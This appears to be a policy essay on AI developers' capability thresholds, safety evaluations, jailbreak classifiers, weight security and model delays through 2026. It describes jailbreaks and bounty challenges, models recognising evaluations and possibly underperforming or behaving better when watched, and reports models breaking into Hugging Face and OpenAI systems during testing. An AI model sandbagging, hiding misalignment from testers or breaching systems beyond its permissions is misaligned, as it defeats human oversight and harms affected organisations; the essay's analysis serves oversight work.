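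A model that raises the attacker's chance of success only from 9 to 11 percent would reach a fixed tripwire of 10 percent, but one that raises it from 1 to 8 percent would not, even though it makes success eight times as likely. Testers therefore have to know what the same person could do without the model.

Changing the other figures produces a different tripwire. If the attacker has millions of dollars and a staff of recent PhDs, basic coaching no longer helps much, so the tripwire becomes the ability to replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic now uses roughly this threshold for novel weapons.

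### Where the companies draw the line

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July lists the company's current thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, has two levels. "High" capabilities call for safeguards before release, and "Critical" ones also call for safeguards during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, uses "critical capability levels". The table paraphrases the main thresholds in each.

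| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | Significantly helps people with a basic technical background make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage | High: gives such people meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
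| Novel weapons | Can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without people | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
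| AI research | Can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer. Critical: fully automates AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any AI research team at similar cost |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind agree most closely about known weapons, where all three worry about AI helping people who could not succeed alone. Google DeepMind defines its capability levels by the harm that would follow, which is closer to what matters but harder to test. OpenAI and Anthropic describe abilities, so testers have a better idea of what to look for.

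How much risk a model appears to add also depends on what it is compared with. In 2023 Anthropic measured added risk against "today's" search engines and textbooks. If that baseline is updated to include earlier AI models, each new model may add only a little risk, and many small increases could add up to great danger without any model crossing a threshold. Anthropic's current threshold for novel weapons avoids this by comparing a model with a world where the best AI is from 2023. OpenAI similarly compares its models' help in making known weapons with the tools available in 2021.

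The largest gap is in cyber. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold that would call for a response like OpenAI's slowing of Astra, though the company can still hold a model back. Karnofsky's doubts about the scale of cyber damage are some defence of the omission, but it is harder to defend after a summer in which AI models broke into another company's systems.

Automated research is the hardest of these capabilities to define. In Anthropic's example of "double the rate of progress", computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, for a combined ninefold improvement. Doubling the rate would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold improvement. The definition also requires it to be plausible that much of the increase comes from AI doing the research, and that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

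In July Anthropic added that it would not consider this threshold crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. For example, if the supply of chips grew more slowly and AI systems doing research exactly made up for the loss, the threshold would remain uncrossed even though the company had come to depend on AI for much of its research. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

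### What happens when a company moves a threshold

Anthropic publishes a record of the revisions to its safety policy, some of which corrected mistakes. The 2023 version had a threshold for autonomous replication, roughly a model's ability to keep itself running and acquire resources without human help. In October 2024 the company turned this into a checkpoint that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards. It explained that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threat, and that it no longer thought the abilities it had described were dangerous enough to need those safeguards.

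The same revision added a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic split in March 2025 into two: automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and dramatically accelerating progress. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. The July version has no entry-level threshold, although Anthropic writes in it that adding earlier or more measurable thresholds may be sensible. The company had meanwhile promised to analyse the risk of sabotage by its more capable models whether or not they crossed the entry-level threshold, so it did much of the work that threshold would have required.

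The change to the novel-weapons threshold is more troubling. Until May 2026 a model crossed it if it could "significantly help" dangerous actors, but now the model must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says the new wording better matches the threat it is concerned about. But according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company acknowledged in its August 2026 Risk Report that its models may give significant help in this area, and concluded that they do not meet the new threshold.

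An if-then commitment is a bargain between people who expect danger soon and sceptics who don't. The first group gives up a general pause, and may get nothing in return if the company raises the threshold as its models approach it. Lowering the threshold without good evidence would wrong the sceptics, by imposing a delay they had not agreed to. The company is more likely to raise the threshold than to lower it, because it loses money from the delay.

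Some critics suggest that an if-then commitment written in 2020 would have required a pause once AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. The critics think companies should honour the commitments they would have made then, by pausing until safety researchers agree on what protection is necessary. They think apparent danger is enough reason to stop, even if a model has not strictly met each condition.

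Nobody made those promises in 2020, and it is easy to write a tripwire once the events have happened. A good general reply is that people are bad at predicting which abilities will be dangerous. Anthropic's replication threshold supports this. A company that had followed the 2023 text exactly might have delayed a model because of an ability that it later judged not to need the stronger safeguards. But this reply applies only to thresholds that measured the wrong thing. A model that significantly helps a capable team of weapon-makers is still dangerous even if it cannot replace the team's leading expert.

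In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts models substituting for experts as a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that scenario. He no longer takes companies' thresholds literally. If a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold, and if a model is obviously dangerous without crossing one, he expects the company to act anyway. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good decisions about releases. He would still like companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case should not count, and to accept some real disadvantage in doing so. He does not want to forbid all loosening of the rules, because companies would then never write strict ones.

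*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, defends the 2026 rewrite by arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep. That is a fair defence of admitting that a promise has failed, but it does not restore the bargain. If Mowshowitz's description is right, outsiders are relying on a company's judgement at the moment of decision, which agreeing on a threshold in advance was meant to prevent.

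### From the ideal experiment to a set of questions

In Karnofsky's ideal test for his weapons tripwire, determined and reasonably talented people without relevant expertise try to produce and release a particular weapon, using basic equipment, ordinary reference material and the AI model. A control group tries the same thing without the model. Nobody could run this experiment safely, so practical tests have to estimate what its result would be.

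It also gives an idea of how large a good test must be. If 29 people tried with the model's help and all failed, a tester could be about 95 percent confident that the true chance of success was below 10 percent, because the probability of 29 failures in a row would otherwise be at most 0.9²⁹, or about 5 percent. If one person succeeded, the tester would need 46 people in total to be equally confident. At $50,000 each, 29 attempts would cost about $1.5 million and take six months, not counting the control group. A large developer can easily afford that, but it may have a better model before the results arrive.

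The nearest practical substitute is laboratory work on a safe stand-in, such as a pathogen that presents similar technical problems but does not spread between people. Participants might attempt only the hardest steps. Testers can also replace the AI with a human expert who advises novices over chat. They can use the transcripts to see where novices get stuck and when advice helps, and turn the expert's answers into quicker tests for AI models. The experiment also checks the threat model, because if a human expert cannot coach novices remotely, an equally knowledgeable AI probably cannot either.

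For state weapons programmes, Karnofsky cites a Cold War precedent, the Nth Country Experiment. The Lawrence Livermore Laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design a nuclear weapon without access to classified information. A modern version could give people from second-tier programmes an AI model and a harmless task that normally requires top-tier expertise.

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run and the furthest from the ideal experiment. A model that cannot answer questions about laboratory biology is unlikely to be a good adviser, so a low score is reassuring. A high score is much less informative, because answering questions is easier than guiding someone through months of practical work. In 2024 Anthropic therefore set a deliberately low threshold for Claude 3 and treated a pass as a reason to consult experts and read transcripts, so that a false alarm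 would take up some staff time instead of causing a delay. Karnofsky warned that this would stop working once models regularly passed the easy tests, because those tests would then provide neither reassurance nor a clear sign of danger.

### Bringing out a model's full ability

Testers can also underestimate a model's capabilities by using it badly. A model that fails when asked a question once may succeed when it can reason step by step, use software tools or make several attempts. Researchers call bringing out a model's best performance "elicitation". METR (2024) published a testing protocol that allows for the gap between what testers have elicited and what the model could do. In its first framework, OpenAI promised to test versions of its models that were specially trained for the misuse in question and had no protections, because an attacker might obtain something similar.

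Companies have sometimes left simple steps out of their tests. Anthropic admitted in October 2024 that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, including asking the model to write out its reasoning and choosing the best of several answers. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated the model's capabilities. But both techniques are well known and need few resources, so an attacker would probably use them.

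A model can also score too high if the test's questions or answers have appeared on the public web, because it may have memorised them in training and be unable to solve a new problem of the same kind. This causes false alarms, so test designers often keep their material private, although that makes the test harder for outsiders to check.

Developers can allow for some error by acting before a model reaches the tripwire. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the company would test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines the computing power spent on training with improvements in method. It would set its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the warning would come at 100. In the worst case, a model at 99 units would pass and the next test would come at 396, still below 600.

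The arithmetic is sound, but testers needed to know which score meant a model was six times short of the danger, and they did not. Anthropic said that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that its methods could not predict buffers with confidence. In October 2024 it replaced the number with informal estimates of how much more capable its models were likely to become. It also began running full evaluations every six months instead of every three, because frequent deadlines had left teams too little time to improve their tests.

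### What the uplift trials found

Uplift trials compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, so they come closest to the ideal experiment. Their results have differed greatly depending on whether participants worked on paper or in a laboratory.

In a trial reported in Claude Opus 4's 2025 system card, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, while those who also had a version of Claude without the usual safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. The estimate was imprecise because each group had only about ten people.

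*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers a wider range of computer-based work. Novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they outperformed experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models often did better alone than with novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using them as effectively as possible. A test of novices can therefore understate the danger from somebody who has learned to use a model well.

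The most important laboratory trial is reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The research group Active Site ran it between June and August 2025, randomly assigning 153 novices to work with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The novices attempted five practical tasks that together resemble the workflow for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the workflow, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

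This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help, because there were so few successes in either group. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The study's best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a modest reduction to a large increase.

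More recent trials have used trained participants. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, described in its *System Card* (2026), with PhD biologists. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, the model could save even experts substantial time, and Anthropic considered it likely to have crossed the threshold for known weapons. But no participant produced a plan that both benefited greatly from the model and was credible enough to carry out. That result is more informative about novel weapons than about novices, since PhD biologists already have the background that Karnofsky's attacker lacks.

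The trials make it hard to claim confidently either that current models are harmless in the hands of novices or that they make novices dangerous. The paper-based tests probably exaggerate the danger, because they don't test the practical skills that most of Active Site's participants lacked. The laboratory result is more realistic, but it concerns models that were more than a year old by late 2026, so a developer can't rely on it alone to assess a new model.

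### Judging models that pass the tests

Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety research, has argued that capability evaluations are not on track to fill the role that if-then commitments give them. Anthropic's experience in 2026 supports this. Its August Risk Report covers Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than its best released model. Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

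The remaining measurements do not agree well. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 scored 62.8 percent on a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 54.8 percent for the earlier Mythos Preview. But Model 2 was ahead by only about a month of normal progress on Anthropic's general index of capabilities. He suspects that the index understates its ability because Anthropic built the model mainly for internal work. The specialised score is probably more relevant to a threshold about automated research, but neither measures how close the model is to replacing the whole research staff.

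When tests stop distinguishing between models, developers turn to expert judgement. Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons, and describes the second judgement as much less clear. For the later Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. The review notes that this conclusion relies heavily on subjective work by a few experts. It also questions whether Anthropic elicited the model's full ability on an automated test of RNA sequence design.

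METR (2026) reached a similar verdict about automated research. It agreed with Anthropic's February Risk Report that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate to establish this. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions. Employees know the models well and are worth asking, but their employer would bear the consequences if they said that the threshold had been crossed.

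Testing is also difficult because models can recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for people. A model that recognises a test could deliberately do badly if the test measures its abilities, or act better than it would elsewhere if the test measures its behaviour. Training the model on the task, which is already part of good elicitation, gives some protection against deliberate underperformance but little against models behaving better during tests.

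Anthropic concludes in the August report that test awareness only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models are safe. Mowshowitz thinks this is too optimistic, because test awareness undermines the assessments most when a model is dangerously misaligned. He has a good point, since a harmless model that recognises a test will behave much as it does elsewhere, but a dangerously misaligned one may behave better than usual to avoid detection. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weakest as evidence about the models that testers most need to catch.

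Rapid progress makes this harder. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (20 November 2026) tracks models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months.

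To set a human baseline for a 27-hour task, testers have to pay a skilled person for more than three working days, and they need several people and many tasks. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested, so human performance is no longer an upper benchmark. Much real research also has no answer that a computer can check. METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but evaluators have to rely more on judgement to score them. If the trend continues, time horizons will more than triple in six months, the longest interval that Anthropic allows between its Risk Reports. Anthropic also publishes analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, and at this rate those may matter more than the scheduled reports.

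As the earlier example with a test showed, a missed danger can do far more harm than a false alarm when the possible loss is very large. By the same logic, Karnofsky advises that once a model does well on the hardest test anyone can practically run, the developer should assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous capability and act accordingly. Developers have done roughly this for known biological weapons, and OpenAI did it for Astra's cyber capabilities. For novel weapons and automated research, Anthropic has instead relied on expert judgement that its models remain below the thresholds. For these same thresholds, it recommends that the whole industry adopt protections strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, and it says it cannot commit to meeting that standard alone.

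## The required safeguards and what they cost users and developers

Once a test shows that a model has a tripwire capability, or the developer can no longer rule it out, the "then" half of the commitment takes effect. Nearly all the safeguards it requires either limit how the model is used or protect its weights. Limits on use mostly burden customers, including some with good reasons to ask about viruses or software flaws, while weight security mostly burdens the developer's staff.

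### Limits on use

The simplest safeguard is to train the model to refuse dangerous requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, but people keep finding "jailbreaks", ways of getting a model to ignore its restrictions, so developers now add further safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic outlined a plan with four layers. Access controls set how strict the safeguards are for each group of users. Classifiers, which are AI models that recognise dangerous material, screen users' messages and the model's answers, and can cut off an answer partway through. Afterwards, a cheap model picks out suspicious conversations and a stronger model studies them. When a new jailbreak turns up, staff patch the weakness and retrain the classifiers.

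If three layers each independently missed one attempt in ten, only one in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers let more through, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past one classifier will probably get past the next.

Most of the published measurements concern classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong, Mu and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding classifiers cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also raised refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by almost a quarter. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both burdens in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their system uses little computing to screen every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more. It refused 0.05 percent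 of real traffic.

That average doesn't show which users are refused. If one user in 2,000 were a biologist and the classifiers blocked every question the biologists asked, the overall rate would still be 0.05 percent. A virologist may run into the safeguard every day even if most users never notice it.

People also find jailbreaks that automated tests miss. In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a demonstration of its classifiers for a week. The 339 participants logged more than 300,000 chat interactions, and four teams earned $55,000 between them, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Their successes included a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden topics. Even if only a few people can find a universal jailbreak, they can share it with everyone else.

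Anthropic can now test its safeguards for jailbreaks much faster. It aimed to build, by January 2027, a system that could find jailbreaks at least as well as all its bounty hunters together, and it met this goal on 6 October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It compared an automated system with the bounty programmes it ran between 20 April and 11 September, using eight challenges and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and equalled it in the other, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests*. It needed 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounty programmes stayed open for weeks or months.

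If anything, this means the classifiers had weaknesses that the bounty hunters missed, not that they are secure. The automated system's advantage is speed. A developer that can test a safeguard in two days has less reason to hold a model back for months while it finds out whether the safeguard works. However, attackers may build similar systems.

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models, because a setting intended for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used a Claude model to search the transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing, and staff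 who read the 62 found no clearly concerning misuse.

The result is reassuring about those contractors, but less so about the public. Even if none of the 50,000 was an attacker, the true rate in a similar population could plausibly be as high as 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 people among 100 million users. The episode also shows why developers should test their safeguards as they run in practice, since Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had not considered these platforms.

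Monitoring also reduces privacy, because checking conversations afterwards normally means storing them, which some businesses cannot accept. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new system that monitors automatically for misuse without retaining customers' data. That removes one objection to monitoring, but Anthropic could not have investigated the contractors' exchanges without stored transcripts.

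### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes every limit on its use. It is hard to define how much security is enough, because a single weakness can defeat the other protections. The usual measure comes from the research organisation RAND, where *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker it should usually stop.

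| RAND level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

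The right security level depends on who would want the model. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends roughly level 2 for a model that gives dangerous help with chemical or biological weapons, but level 4 for one that can automate AI research. This is presumably because terrorists are rarely expert hackers, while a rival government would want a model that does research. But level 2 looks low for a model that could help cause a pandemic, because terrorists do not have to steal the weights themselves. A criminal gang that could defeat level 2 might sell the weights or post them online.

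Many of the protections work by slowing ordinary tasks. Under plans Anthropic published in 2024, employees get only temporary access to model weights, and only after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. Their computers run only approved software, and their research tools work without direct access to the weights. The plans also include planting fake weights to trap intruders and sweeping offices for listening devices.

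Other protections take advantage of the size of the weights. When Anthropic activated its stricter safeguards in May 2025, it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. A thief could copy a one-terabyte model in less than three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The limit has little effect on customers, because a written answer is tiny compared with the weights.

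Developers publish little about what these safeguards cost. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment quotes Anthropic as having "had to greatly ramp up hiring" in security, red-teaming and related teams to have a reasonable chance of being ready in time. Rewards for outsiders who find flaws are easier to document. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that OpenAI now pays nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical security flaws. These sums are trivial compared with the salaries of a large security team, and probably also with the value of the research time that staff lose to approvals and locked-down computers.

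A developer can also save money by narrowing the standard. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic amended its security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders and by any insider working for a state. Until then the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. Insiders are among the attackers that RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop, and the timing makes it look as if Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it had. Still, stopping a determined insider is very hard, and it may be sensible to leave that for later.

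Developers cannot reach level 5, the highest security level, through spending alone. The RAND team judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach it and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. GovAI notes that Anthropic's 2026 safety roadmap included "moonshot" research projects to achieve unprecedented security, and the company had launched them by April. If a commitment required level 5, which matters mainly for preventing theft by rival states, the developer would have to wait for research that has no completion date.

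### When a safeguard can replace a delay

If a safeguard works and is ready, users usually lose much less from it than from a delay, because a good safeguard withholds only a small part of the model rather than all of it. Suppose a model benefits its users equally every month. A safeguard that removes 1 percent of that benefit would take 25 years to remove as much as a three-month delay. One that removed 24 percent, roughly the added computing and refusals in the 2025 classifier study combined, would take about a year, and developers often replace their models within that time. The 24 percent figure also overstates the loss, since users usually value a model at more than it costs to run.

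The comparison depends on whether developers can separate dangerous requests from useful ones. This is feasible for much of the knowledge behind chemical and biological weapons, because hardly any customers need instructions for producing a nerve agent. It is harder in virology, where vaccine research and weapons research overlap.

In cybersecurity, useful and dangerous requests are often identical, since attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes using an unreleased model to find critical flaws in browsers and operating systems. The same model combined flaws into working attacks, including one that could take over a Linux machine without its user doing anything.

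After tests showed that GPT-6 Astra could develop exploits (working attacks on a flaw), OpenAI limited the model to reviewing and patching code, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). This withholds the most dangerous step, but defenders also need exploits to prove that a flaw is real and to check that a patch works. An attacker who learns about a flaw from a code review may still be able to write the exploit without the model.

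When a developer can't tell from a request's content whether to allow it, the developer can consider who is making it. Under vetted access, approved users get a more capable model or looser safeguards. In a 2024 plan, Anthropic proposed judging applicants on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their intended use was. Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber for trusted defenders, according to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026). Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic merged its two programmes for security professionals into one with three tiers of access.

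The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first gave selected organisations its restricted Mythos model, had verified at least 129,000 software flaws by October. Restricting access let defenders benefit without waiting for an unrestricted release, which would have given attackers the model on the same day.

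Vetting excludes people who deserve access but have not applied for it, or who need it too suddenly to be vetted in time, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. Approving hospitals, software maintainers and other likely targets in advance would help, but it would also create more accounts for an attacker to steal or misuse. Vetting can also be careless. Many of the outside vendors that recruited Anthropic's contractors could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. The Next Web reports that, in a separate incident, a few contractors used a flaw to reach models outside their assigned work. These models included Mythos Preview, which was exposed for about two weeks with no biological classifiers blocking its answers.

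A head start for defenders is useful only if they can fix what they find. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found more than 29,000 possible flaws in important software over six months but had the staff to review only about 6,000. At that rate, reviewing the rest would take almost two more years, and the software's maintainers would still have to write patches and get people to install them. Holding back a model for three months would do little to reduce such a backlog. Paying more people to review and repair software, or using AI to help them, would make both the head start and any further delay more useful.

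Developers may still need to wait to release models where neither classifiers nor vetting is good enough. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### The dispute over open-weight models

Almost none of these safeguards work once a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer cannot screen conversations on other people's computers, ban an account or recall a flawed version. Removing the refusal training is also cheap, as researchers cited in Karnofsky's primer showed with Meta's Llama 2 models.

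This is the case for a tripwire that bars publication. A published model may also become more dangerous over time, as people find better ways to use it and connect it to better tools. A developer therefore has to judge what the model could do in a few years as well as on release day.

The case against banning the publication of model weights begins with the benefits of openness. People can run an open-weight model without sending private data to a company, adapt it to a local language or a specialised job, and keep using it if the company changes its prices or closes their account. Outside researchers can examine how it works, and defenders can use it during an attack without asking permission. A ban would take these benefits away from all users, including the great majority who have no interest in weapons.

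Opponents also ask how much danger a new open model adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* for measuring this "marginal risk" against closed models and existing technology such as search engines. If a comparable model is already available to download, barring another prevents little harm. A national rule also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing, so it might drive users to foreign models without making anyone safer.

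OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported it in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a malicious user might. The resulting model stayed below OpenAI's "High" thresholds. In biology it slightly outperformed existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance the frontier.

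A demanding test gave OpenAI a reason to publish its model, so a tripwire need not amount to a ban on open models. But comparing each model with the best existing open one can let many small increases in capability add up. A fixed limit on absolute capability would prevent that, though it would be hard to justify once someone else had published a model above it.

Developers could also keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model's training data. Karnofsky doubted in 2024 that they could find all of it, and warned that removing it might weaken a model's general grasp of biology. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by filtering out material relevant to biological threats, and found no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood extensive attempts to teach them the missing material, much better than models with safeguards added after training.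 But these were small models, and they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it. Filtering looks more promising for biology, where scarce knowledge matters a lot, than for cybersecurity, where a model that is good at programming can work out much of the dangerous knowledge itself.

The value of barring publication depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI put the average lag at about three months. At the end of 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese. They are still some months behind the strongest public models, and further behind the even stronger models that leading companies have not released. A lag of a few months is significant because, on the trend METR measured, a model six months behind could handle tasks only about a third as long as the leading model could.

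With a lag this short, safeguards on closed models mostly provide time to prepare defences. If a closed model acquires a dangerous skill and an open one matches it six months later, the classifiers and vetting have provided six months to patch software or tighten controls on DNA synthesis. A ban on publication could extend that period, but only if it covered whichever developer would otherwise publish first. Such a ban is easiest to justify for biological weapons, where better defences take years and a single release could be catastrophic. The case is weaker in cybersecurity, since defenders can use an open model too and can repair many of the flaws it finds.

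## What happened when developers delayed or restricted models

If a safeguard is ready when a model needs it, the developer may not have to delay. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic first added special protections against biological weapons, and neither announced a delay. In 2026 their models needed safeguards that weren't ready. Anthropic withheld a finished model from the public, and starting in July both companies stopped some training. No completed delay of known length lasted much longer than two months.

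### The biology safeguards of 2025

According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan told TIME that Claude Opus 4 had done better than earlier models in the company's tests at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic's policy at the time required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could "substantially increase" someone's ability to obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it activated the protections when it released the model on 22 May 2025.

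Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards combined classifiers that block weapons-related requests with tighter security for the model weights. Anthropic had been planning both since at least October 2024. They required computing and staff and led to refusals of some harmless questions, but Anthropic has not published a total cost.

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and use a computer on a user's behalf. As a precaution, OpenAI treated it as the company's first model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards before release, so the company trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and added automated monitoring of conversations about biology. It did not publish the cost of these measures.

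In both cases, a written commitment required safeguards, and the company introduced them. This was a fairly easy test, because neither company had to choose between keeping its commitment and releasing its product. The commitments may still be part of the reason the safeguards were ready, since a company that expects to need a classifier for its next model has a reason to start building it early. Nobody can tell how much of this work the companies would have done anyway.

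### Withholding Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the general public because the model was skilled at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company publicly released Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos with guardrails that block high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

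Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so no written commitment seems to have required this restriction. The organisations in Project Glasswing had about two months to look for flaws before anyone could buy a comparable model from Anthropic. The programme had verified 129,000 flaws by October, but that total includes four months of work after the public release, so the head start probably accounts for only some of them.

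Anthropic has not disclosed how much revenue it gave up. It doesn't seem to have lost its market position, since The Next Web reports that Fable 5 beat its public rivals on all the main benchmarks and briefly put Anthropic ahead of them. A company in second place might have decided differently, because it would not have had a lead to preserve it from falling behind during a two-month wait.

### OpenAI's two pauses

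The delays of summer 2026 followed failures to contain models during testing. OpenAI's models were running with reduced safeguards when they attacked Hugging Face in July, and they also broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

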